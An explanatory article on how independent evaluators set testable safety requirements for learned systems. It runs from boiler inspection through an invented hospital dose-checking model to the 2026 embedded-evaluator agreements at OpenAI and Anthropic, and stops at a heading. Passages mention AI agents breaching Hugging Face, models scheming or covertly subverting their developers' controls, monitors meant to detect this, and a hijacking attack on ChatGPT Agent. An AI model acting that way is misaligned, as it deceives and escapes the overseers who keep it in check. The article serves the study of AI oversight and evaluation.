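# How outside evaluators set safety requirements for learned systems and oversee their correction

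## What an outside evaluator does

An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of a system's developer. The evaluator specifies what the system must and must not do, examines how it behaves, and checks whether the developer's corrections work. The developer is the organisation that trains the system and can change it. Learned systems are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules alone. Some do one specialised job, such as reading X-rays, and others are the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Much of the literature uses "auditor" or "assessor" for the same role as "evaluator".

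A reviewer can read a hand-written rule and work out what the program will do. Training instead produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and a reviewer can usually learn very little from reading them. Evaluators therefore learn about a learned system mostly by trying it. Often the developer allows only black-box access, which means the evaluator can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights, code or training data.

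### From boilers to AI models

Outside safety evaluation is older than computers. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and badly injuring four men. *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history from Meile der Innovationen, attributes the explosion to a crack in the hull that nobody had found in time. Prussia had required state approval for boilers since 1831 and had sent officials to inspect them since 1856, but the Grand Duchy of Baden, where Mannheim lay, had no inspections.

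A year after the explosion, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure their own boilers. They were following an English model. TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* calls Manchester's association the first in the world. Few owners joined until Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to do so in 1868. The association could then afford an engineer, Carl Isambert, who found wedged safety valves, design faults and staff who did not know how to run a boiler safely. He had far fewer complaints on his second tour.

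Similar associations spread across Germany and grew into the inspection companies now called TÜV. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 boilers twenty years later, a fall from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year to 1. But the company is describing its own success, and inspection was not the only thing that changed. Common principles for testing materials were introduced in 1881, and guidelines for calculating boiler bodies in 1884.

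*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early detailed proposal for auditing AI. It described auditing as a structured check of an organisation's past or present conduct against principles, regulations or norms, and named medical AI and self-driving vehicles as candidates. It recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explicitly linked the Mannheim boiler to today's models and argued for building the institutions before the first disaster this time.

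Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition so far in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They add that no established practice yet met this definition, though a few early reviews came close. Access is the hard part, because an evaluator can't find a fault in these systems just by looking, as Isambert could with a wedged valve.

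### Three jobs, and the power to stop a release

The evaluator's work divides into three jobs, which one body may hold or several may share.

An outside evaluator first sets requirements, which are statements of what the system must or must not do. Each must be precise enough to test, so "the model should be safe" does not qualify.

The evaluator judges the system's behaviour by comparing it with the requirements, and records a finding when the system fails to meet a requirement or when there is a gap in the evidence that it does. If the evaluator could not test a requirement at all, they should record that as a finding rather than leave the line blank.

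Overseeing correction begins once the developer has changed something. The evaluator checks that the change cured the failure and did not cause new ones.

Isambert did all three, more or less by default. Meile der Innovationen notes that Germany had no binding common standards until 1881, so inspectors decided what a properly working boiler looked like. This arrangement is quick and flexible, but if the inspector's idea of a sound boiler is wrong, nobody else is in a position to notice. Financial auditing splits the work, with public authorities writing the rules and private firms examining the accounts. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued for much the same split in AI, because governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to move at the industry's pace, while a purely private arrangement could become oversight in appearance only.

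None of these jobs includes the power to permit or stop a release. Prussia's approval requirement was a power of that kind. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, disclaimed this power. It described itself as an independent evaluator and not a regulator, and said that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". Of the four forms of auditing that Brundage and colleagues listed in 2020, only one comes with government-backed power to police and sanction. The others are auditing among several agencies inside a government, auditing by private experts, and internal auditing followed by partial publication.

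Finding that a system fails is a different role from forbidding its use, though one body can hold both. Around 1900, for example, the German states began handing their own official inspection tasks to the boiler associations. In AI at present, the developer itself usually decides whether a system that fails may be used.

### The dose-checking example

Take an invented case. A company has trained a model that gives every medicine order in a hospital a danger score before a nurse gives the dose. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the model flags the order and a pharmacist looks at it. A hospital-safety body, independent of the company, has the task of evaluating the model. It can query the model with made-up patients and orders and read the scores that come back, but it cannot see inside. It has three requirements:

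- The miss limit: the model misses at most 2% of the orders that pharmacists call dangerous.
- The dose rule: the danger score never goes down when only the dose goes up, for drugs where more is always more dangerous.
- The kidney rule: the model rescores a patient's active orders soon after the patient's kidney function falls.

The kidney rule exists because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a dose that was fine on Monday can build up to a harmful level by Wednesday even if no one changes the order.

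These requirements differ in what it takes to show that a system has broken them. The miss limit is a rate, so one missed order does not break it, and the safety body needs many orders to judge it. The dose rule contains the word "never", so a single pair of orders can break it. The kidney rule is about what happens over time, and no test can show that a system has broken it until somebody replaces "soon" with a number of minutes.

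A real test of this kind exists for ordinary hospital software, offered to hospitals by the Leapfrog Group, a US patient-safety organisation. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of its results. Hospital staff enter simulated patients into their own order-entry system. A clinician then enters dangerous orders designed by experts, almost all of them based on real cases of injury or death, and records whether the system warns the clinician or blocks the order. The categories include excessive daily doses and doses unsuited to a patient's kidneys. This kind of black-box testing works on any software, learned or not.

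The mean score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so roughly a third of the dangerous test orders still got no proper warning in the average hospital. The share may be even higher across all hospitals, because the test is voluntary and the hospitals that take it probably care more about safety than the rest.

The Leapfrog test also includes harmless control orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital whose system raises too many alarms on them. The invented miss limit has no such safeguard against false alarms. A model that flagged every order would miss nothing, but the ward would soon learn to ignore it.

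### One round, from specification to closure

A round is one pass of testing, reporting, correction and retesting. The evaluator specifies the requirement before the first round and closes the finding after the last one. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the same cycle of testing, fixing and retesting AI models before deciding whether to release them. The following hypothetical example applies the cycle to the dose rule, using invented numbers.

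The safety body first specifies which drugs the rule covers. It includes morphine but leaves out an epilepsy drug, because too little of that drug can cause a seizure and a higher dose may well be safer. Pharmacists have to make this decision, and if they get it wrong, the rest of the round will enforce the rule for the wrong drugs.

The evaluator then tests the model with pairs of orders that are identical except for the dose. For one patient, the model gives 10 mg of morphine a danger score of 0.62 and 20 mg a score of 0.55. That pair is a counterexample, a specific input or situation in which the system breaks a requirement.

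The report to the developer lists the requirement, the pair of orders, both scores and the version of the model. The safety body also keeps a withheld test set, which contains test cases that it never shows to the developer. A developer who had seen every case could, perhaps unintentionally, train the model to pass only those cases.

The developer makes the correction because only it can change the model. It might retrain the model on more high-dose orders or add a hand-written rule that stops the score from falling. The safety body can accept either fix, as long as the resulting behaviour is correct.

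On the retest, the safety body sends the original morphine pair again, then fresh pairs from the withheld set to see whether the fix works beyond the reported case. It also repeats the tests for the miss limit and the kidney rule, because retraining shifts weights that the model uses for every order. A model that now handles morphine correctly may have started to miss dangerous antibiotic orders that it used to catch. This is called a regression, a failure that a correction introduces in behaviour that was acceptable before.

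If none of this reveals a problem, the safety body can close the finding. Otherwise, another round starts. Closure is the recorded decision that a finding has reached its resolution, together with the evidence for that decision. The accumulated results may go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Checking claims and judging against requirements

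An evaluator can check whether a developer's claims about its system are true and whether the system meets requirements that someone else has set. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) quotes a definition of safety audits as comparing what a business does with what it says it does and with what it should do. The 2026 definition of frontier AI auditing also covers both checks.

A model can fail the safety body's test even though the developer's claim about it is true, or pass even though the claim is false. Suppose the invented developer claims that its model catches 99% of overdoses. The safety body collects 1,000 orders that pharmacists call dangerous, of which 600 are overdoses and 400 involve other problems, such as allergies and clashes between drugs. The model misses 6 of the overdoses, so the claim is true. But it also misses 40 of the other orders, for a total of 46 misses in 1,000, or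 4.6%, which is more than twice the miss limit. Suppose instead that the developer claims to catch 99.5% of all dangerous orders and the model really catches 98.5%. The claim is false, but the model passes. The safety body would still want to know that the claim is false, because it will rely on the developer's word for whatever it cannot test.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* reports that one vendor's medication-safety product scored 94% on the Leapfrog test when it was fully enabled and tested outside the hospital setting. Classen and colleagues found a 2018 average of 65.6% for systems as hospitals actually ran them. The two figures cover different products and samples, so the difference doesn't measure that vendor's shortfall, but it is consistent with the concern behind the test. Hospitals buy record systems and safety tools from separate vendors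 and have a lot of freedom in how they set them up, so an accurate claim about a product as designed may not hold for the product as a hospital runs it.

The big advantage of claim-checking is that it can start immediately. Outside requirements must exist before evaluators can judge a system against them, and the AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that its field had virtually no established standards of best practice. The weakness of claim-checking is that a developer that chooses its own claims also sets the standard it is judged by. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures, not merely validate the ones a company has picked.

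### Why outsiders, and what they lack

The case for outside evaluators rests partly on incentives. Developers test their own systems and know them better than an outsider will, but a company that wants to ship has a reason to judge its precautions sufficient. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also point to groupthink, in which a close-knit team explains away warnings that an outsider would take seriously. Developers may also lack expertise in the field where the system will be used. For example, a machine-learning team may not know which drug combinations a renal pharmacist would consider dangerous.

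There is some evidence that outside evaluation works. The same paper notes that government testers in the UK and the US found safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. This shows that outsiders find real problems, but not how many they miss or how many a better-resourced internal team would have found anyway.

Outside evaluators mostly lack access, time and authority. As of December 2025, most evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access. They often tested the final version shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), whereas incidents such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was working to become an embedded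 evaluator and so had a stake in the argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Access has since begun to widen. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo and three other organisations would work with the company from the inside. The terms still leave a good deal in the developer's hands: OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may speak to, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

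Outside evaluators have little time even when they have good access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR reported SecureBio's case, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

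Authority is the scarcest of the three. Mökander observes that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it, and that safety auditors often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the cooperation of the people they audit. Baden's boiler association had the same trouble for its first two years, until the ministry intervened. Most evaluators of AI models have no such government support, and some also depend on the developers for money or free use of the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms, which leaves evaluators to decide which terms they will accept.

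## Agreeing the evaluator's terms before work starts

Before an evaluator tests anything, it agrees terms with whoever controls the system. The terms set out who appoints and pays the evaluator, what it may examine, who may do the work, whom they may interview, what they may publish and who resolves disputes. An evaluator can run every test correctly and still mislead its readers because of a term it accepted at the start.

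Suppose, in the invented dose-checking example, that the company agrees to an evaluation on adult wards only. The safety body collects 800 dangerous orders for adults and the model misses 12, or 1.5%, which is within the 2% miss limit. On the children's wards, which are out of scope, it would have missed 20 out of 200. The model would therefore have failed a test that covered the whole hospital, with 32 misses in 1,000, or 3.2%. The safety body's report is accurate, but a hospital manager who reads only the word "passed" may switch the model on for children too.

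### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face breach came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer and use its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same on 12 September. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

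On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI described all four agreements in its announcement, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted it at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

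Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Evaluators study this stage partly through checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | Task | Duration | Access | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
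| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; later, test OpenAI's monitors | First phase covers one training run; second phase still under discussion in November | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | May publish its findings |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a larger follow-up intended for 2027 | A handful of models, their raw reasoning text, selected internal tests, safety case documents | Public report on released models only; full version for a board committee |
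| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by examining model internals | Continuing collaboration | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo and METR both look for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Otherwise the four have little overlap, so if one makes a mistake, the other three are unlikely to catch it.

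### Who appoints and who pays

OpenAI chose all four evaluators, and Anthropic also chooses its own. Experts cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* saw this as a problem for independence. A developer that picks its evaluators can influence them without pressuring them directly, because it can invite back the ones whose reports it finds acceptable, and the others will notice. But there is no sign that OpenAI sought lenient evaluators. Mowshowitz, who thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, calls the four "credible partners".

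Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce still has something to lose, because it needs an invitation to do the deeper assessment it wants at OpenAI in early 2027 and eventually to embed its people in AI companies on a larger scale.

Of the four main ways to fund this work, developer fees are the simplest, and they can grow with the amount of testing. But many evaluators are small, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that a small organisation can come to rely on a single company's contracts. Its staff may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

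Philanthropic funding avoids the commercial tie. Koivula and Tlaie say it has helped to fill the gap so far but is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also have their own interests, so the risks that worry them are likely to get attention first.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer a pooled levy, in which each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. At the spending levels they used in 2025, between $19 billion and $100 billion, a company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed American companies pay for a financial audit. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to rotate off that company after a set period.

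The levy would break the link between a particular report and a particular payment. It would give evaluators access to a company only if paying into the fund also obliged the company to admit whichever evaluator the fund chose. A voluntary levy is also weak because a company can stop contributing after a bad report.

Public money deals with the payment problem best, because publicly funded evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do not have to sell their services to developers. They still need the developer's consent, and their agreements with OpenAI are voluntary. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it then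 combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI published this serious finding, but it had chosen to invite CAISI in and could choose what to publish, so the case can't show what happens when a developer would rather keep a finding quiet.

### How far the Enron comparison holds

The standard warning about paid evaluators is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the firm ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

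That is a short account of a complicated scandal, and one scandal cannot show how common the problem is. Koivula and Tlaie cite better evidence from research on ordinary financial audits. They say it finds that such incentives push auditors toward conclusions that suit management, even where nobody commits fraud.

Of the four evaluators at OpenAI, Goodfire is closest to Andersen's position. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that helps debug a training run does useful work but is badly placed to certify the result.

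Apollo has a milder version of the same problem. It has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo now has to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls, and if its earlier tests missed something, it would have to admit that.

The comparison does not hold for what the auditor could see. In Koivula and Tlaie's account, Andersen had warning signs in front of it and kept quiet. Apollo complained publicly, within weeks of the announcement, that it cannot see enough. Changing how the auditor is paid might have helped at Enron, but it would do little for Apollo because its disagreement with OpenAI is about scope.

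### Who sets the scope

OpenAI left the approach fairly open in earlier outside testing. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability and making their own claim about it. For GPT-5, these capabilities included long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking.

OpenAI set out a more structured approach on 22 September 2026, in a document with four areas for review and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the approach is based on safety claims. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Together, these claims make up a safety case. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence supports the case,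 whether the team kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which gives them partial knowledge of the system's internals.

Building the scope around claims lets both sides know in advance what would count as failure. But a risk that nobody made a claim about may get no attention.

Apollo's agreement follows this pattern and covers four claims:

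- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

These are broad claims, and OpenAI probably did not impose them, since Apollo had published its own list of four claims about scheming on 1 October, more than six weeks before the announcement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, however, Apollo's access to evidence is limited to the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Within those limits, it can see relevant code and datasets, examine the results of reinforcement learning runs and query intermediate checkpoints.

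Apollo and OpenAI argued over those limits in early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

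The two statements can be reconciled if the largest training run in the company's history was only one part of one model's training. In that case, Apollo could examine the first claim for that run but would have little basis for assessing the third, which is about how every model behaved in use inside the company. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

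Neither OpenAI nor Apollo Research has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how each decision affected its conclusions. Such a log is a very small burden on the developer and would have made the December dispute much shorter.

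METR has the most freedom to choose its methods. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but in the first phase it can study only the one run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones reported, that this is less than METR had proposed in October. If the worst behaviour arises in a smaller run or after training has finished, METR won't find it in the first phase.

### Who may do the work, and whom they may interview

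OpenAI must review and approve every member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. But a critic who has written harshly about the company could easily look like a confidentiality risk, and outsiders would not know why that person was missing from the team. The evaluator could guard against this by asking for a written reason for each refusal and publishing the number of refusals.

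The companies worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Few people can do this work, so the second measure could limit an evaluator to one client at a time. The evaluator would then depend more on that client, while pooled funding and rotation are supposed to reduce such dependence.

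Interviews raise a similar problem because OpenAI decides which employees are on the approved list, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

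An employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning probably won't say so if the employer knows about the conversation beforehand. Even if the approved employees are honest, they may not be the ones who saw the official process go wrong, because OpenAI is likely to approve the people who know that process best. In the invented hospital case, the company would approve the engineer who designed the kidney rescoring but not the night-shift support worker who keeps restarting it.

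Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These messages would be valuable because staff wrote them before knowing that an evaluator would be interested, whereas an interviewee has had time to prepare.

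OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This answers part of the complaint about interviews, but an employee with something awkward to report must still be identified to OpenAI before evaluators can interview them properly. The reply doesn't address Slack.

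### What the evaluator may publish

A developer can keep information out of a report by withholding it from the evaluator, or by letting the evaluator see it and then removing it from the published version. Withholding does more damage, since the evaluator may never learn that the information existed.

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from these reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding looks bad. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

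The weakness of this rule is that it depends on OpenAI's motive. The record that best shows a model learning to deceive may also reveal how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could remove it for a legitimate reason, and readers would lose the same evidence as if it had acted in bad faith. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and labs told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions. It is also unclear what happens if Apollo refuses a redaction. Apollo writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, while UA.News describes OpenAI as able to limit the evidence that Apollo publishes.

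Apollo's terms for using what employees say are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the invented safety body that the company left dialysis patients out of the training data. Under these terms, the safety body could not publish the claim on the engineer's word. It would first look for the gap in the data files and could publish if it found it. If it had no access to the files, it would ask the company to attest. If the company agreed, it would in effect be making the statement itself. If the company refused, the safety body could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation about the training data and had not received one, but not what the engineer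 had said.

A decent argument for this rule is that employees misremember things and one person's account of a large company may be wrong. The rule works well for facts recorded in files but badly for those that only interviews reveal, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore an alarm. The company may also be able to work out who talked from a request for attestation.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can request redactions. Transluce will also test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, and it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction may matter more, because the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already judged fit to release, which are likely to be the better-behaved ones. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the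 OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. The delay is sensible when publication would give attackers a working method, but readers who see only the repaired system may underestimate how bad the original fault was.

### Settling disputes and disclosing conflicts

Transluce first takes a dispute about access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee is independent of management, at least formally, but every step stays within OpenAI and the foundation behind it, so an outside arbitrator would be more convincing.

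A slow dispute procedure favours the developer even if it is fair. Transluce has six weeks on site. If an argument about one set of transcripts takes two weeks to go through every stage of escalation, a third of the pilot is over before anyone reads them. An evaluator could ask for a fixed deadline for each decision, or for the six weeks to be paused while a dispute is open.

Evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest because they cannot remove all of them. Under OpenAI's principles, assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025. In January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so a full disclosure would now cover its investors as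 well as its clients.

Disclosure helps readers judge how much to discount a report, but it doesn't remove the bias. A useful disclosure statement would list payments, free computing, shares, earlier joint work, job offers and any hope of future access. Evaluators rarely think of future access as a conflict, though it may be the biggest one for a nonprofit that takes no fees.

### What became of the September pledges

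OpenAI's agreements do not give evaluators employee-like access, and the evaluators acknowledge this. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November it signed an agreement for much less access and called it an ambitious first step. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the programme as giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

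Both descriptions can be accurate. Outside evaluators have rarely seen checkpoints and training records of this kind, but an OpenAI employee would still find it strange to need permission to speak to colleagues. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI tied the agreements to a voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's commitment, which Mowshowitz reads as a possible retreat from that stronger promise.

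Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic had shifted its position in talks with some evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

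Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It said that with new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. New firms, which have the least standing to object, therefore start with less freedom. Before relying on a report, readers need to know whether the firm that wrote it was new to Anthropic.

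In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the details of access and reporting were still unsettled. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers employee-level access, as reported in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. On access, this is much closer to the September pledge than anything OpenAI has agreed to.

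Six people may still be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag that evaluators with employee-level access also get an employee's volume of documents, and that a team this size will spend most of its effort keeping up. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners whose staff rotate. He has seen two-person security audits find real problems in the areas the auditors had time to check but provide no basis for conclusions about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable, and an evaluator could write that requirement into the agreement at the start.

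## Turning domain knowledge into testable requirements

Once the terms are signed, the evaluator needs requirements to test the system against. The people who understand a hazard best seldom describe it in a testable form. A kidney pharmacist might say that the hypothetical dose-checking model has to "keep an eye on the kidneys". This is good advice, but two testers could interpret it differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

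### From a hazard to a verdict

The safety body in the invented case can turn the pharmacist's advice into a test in six steps:

1. Name the hazard. A patient's kidneys weaken, a drug builds up in the body, and nobody changes the order.
2. State who could come to harm, and how badly. Inpatients on the antibiotic gentamicin can lose their hearing permanently if it builds up.
3. Set an acceptable limit. No dangerous order may go without an alarm for more than 10 minutes after the kidney result arrives.
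4. Define the conditions of use. The rule covers every ward whose laboratory results reach the model electronically.
5. Choose a measurable property. The evaluator records the highest danger score during those 10 minutes.
6. Fix how to reach a verdict. Two pharmacists decide which orders are dangerous without seeing the model's scores, a third settles disagreements, and one late alarm breaks the rule.

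Pharmacists can work out the 10-minute limit from ward routine. If a nurse could give the next dose 15 minutes after the result, the limit leaves a pharmacist five minutes to stop that dose.

The 2% miss limit is harder to justify. If clinicians write 600 dangerous orders a year, a 2% limit allows the model to miss 12. If nurses catch three-quarters of those at the bedside, 3 reach patients, and if one in three does serious harm, the hospital is accepting about one serious injury a year. A hospital board can debate that injury rate much more usefully than a 2% miss limit. If the board would accept only one serious injury every ten years, the limit has to fall to 0.2%. The nurses' catch rate is the least certain number, because nurses may check less carefully once they get used to the model. If they catch only half, a 2% limit allows two serious injuries a year.

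This calculation combines how bad the harm is, how often people face it, and whether anyone can still prevent it. Car makers call these severity, exposure and controllability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies them to an AI model used inside Google to decide how rigorous the evidence for its safety should be. The reviewers first had to define "severe harm" themselves, because the developer's safety case did not.

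### Error limits by group and condition

An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Say the safety body collects 1,000 dangerous orders, 900 for patients with working kidneys and 100 for patients on dialysis. The model misses 9 of the 900 and 8 of the 100. Its overall miss rate is 1.7%, which is within the limit, but it misses 8% of the dangerous orders for dialysis patients.

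The safety body therefore applies the 2% limit separately to adults, children and dialysis patients, and to conditions such as a missing body weight. Pharmacists should choose these groups before anyone sees the results. If the company chose them afterwards, it could hide a problem by merging dialysis patients into a larger group. An evaluator that tried forty groupings would probably find one that failed by chance. Each group also needs enough cases to support a verdict.

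The limit on misses needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. The safety body might allow alarms on at most 5% of harmless orders. In a hospital with 2,000 harmless orders a day, that means up to 100 needless alarms a day. The pharmacists have to say whether they could review that many properly.

### Relations between inputs and outputs

Nobody knows the correct danger score for most orders, but pharmacists can often say how two scores should compare. The dose rule is a monotonicity requirement, meaning the output (the danger score) may move in only one direction as an input (the dose) rises.

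The morphine pair from the first round, with scores of 0.62 and 0.55, breaks the rule by 0.07. If the model raises an alarm at 0.70, neither order would have triggered one, so a tester who watched only the alarms would have missed the fault.

Under an invariance requirement, the output must stay the same when something irrelevant changes. An order for 1 g should get the same score as an order for 1,000 mg, and a patient's surname should make no difference. Domain experts have to decide what is irrelevant. A programmer might treat the patient's sex as irrelevant, but a pharmacist would not, because some drugs are dangerous in pregnancy.

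Testers can check thousands of such pairs without asking a pharmacist to label any of them. But a model that gave every order a score of 0.30 would satisfy both requirements and never raise an alarm, so the requirements only work alongside a limit on misses.

### A limit taken from human eyesight

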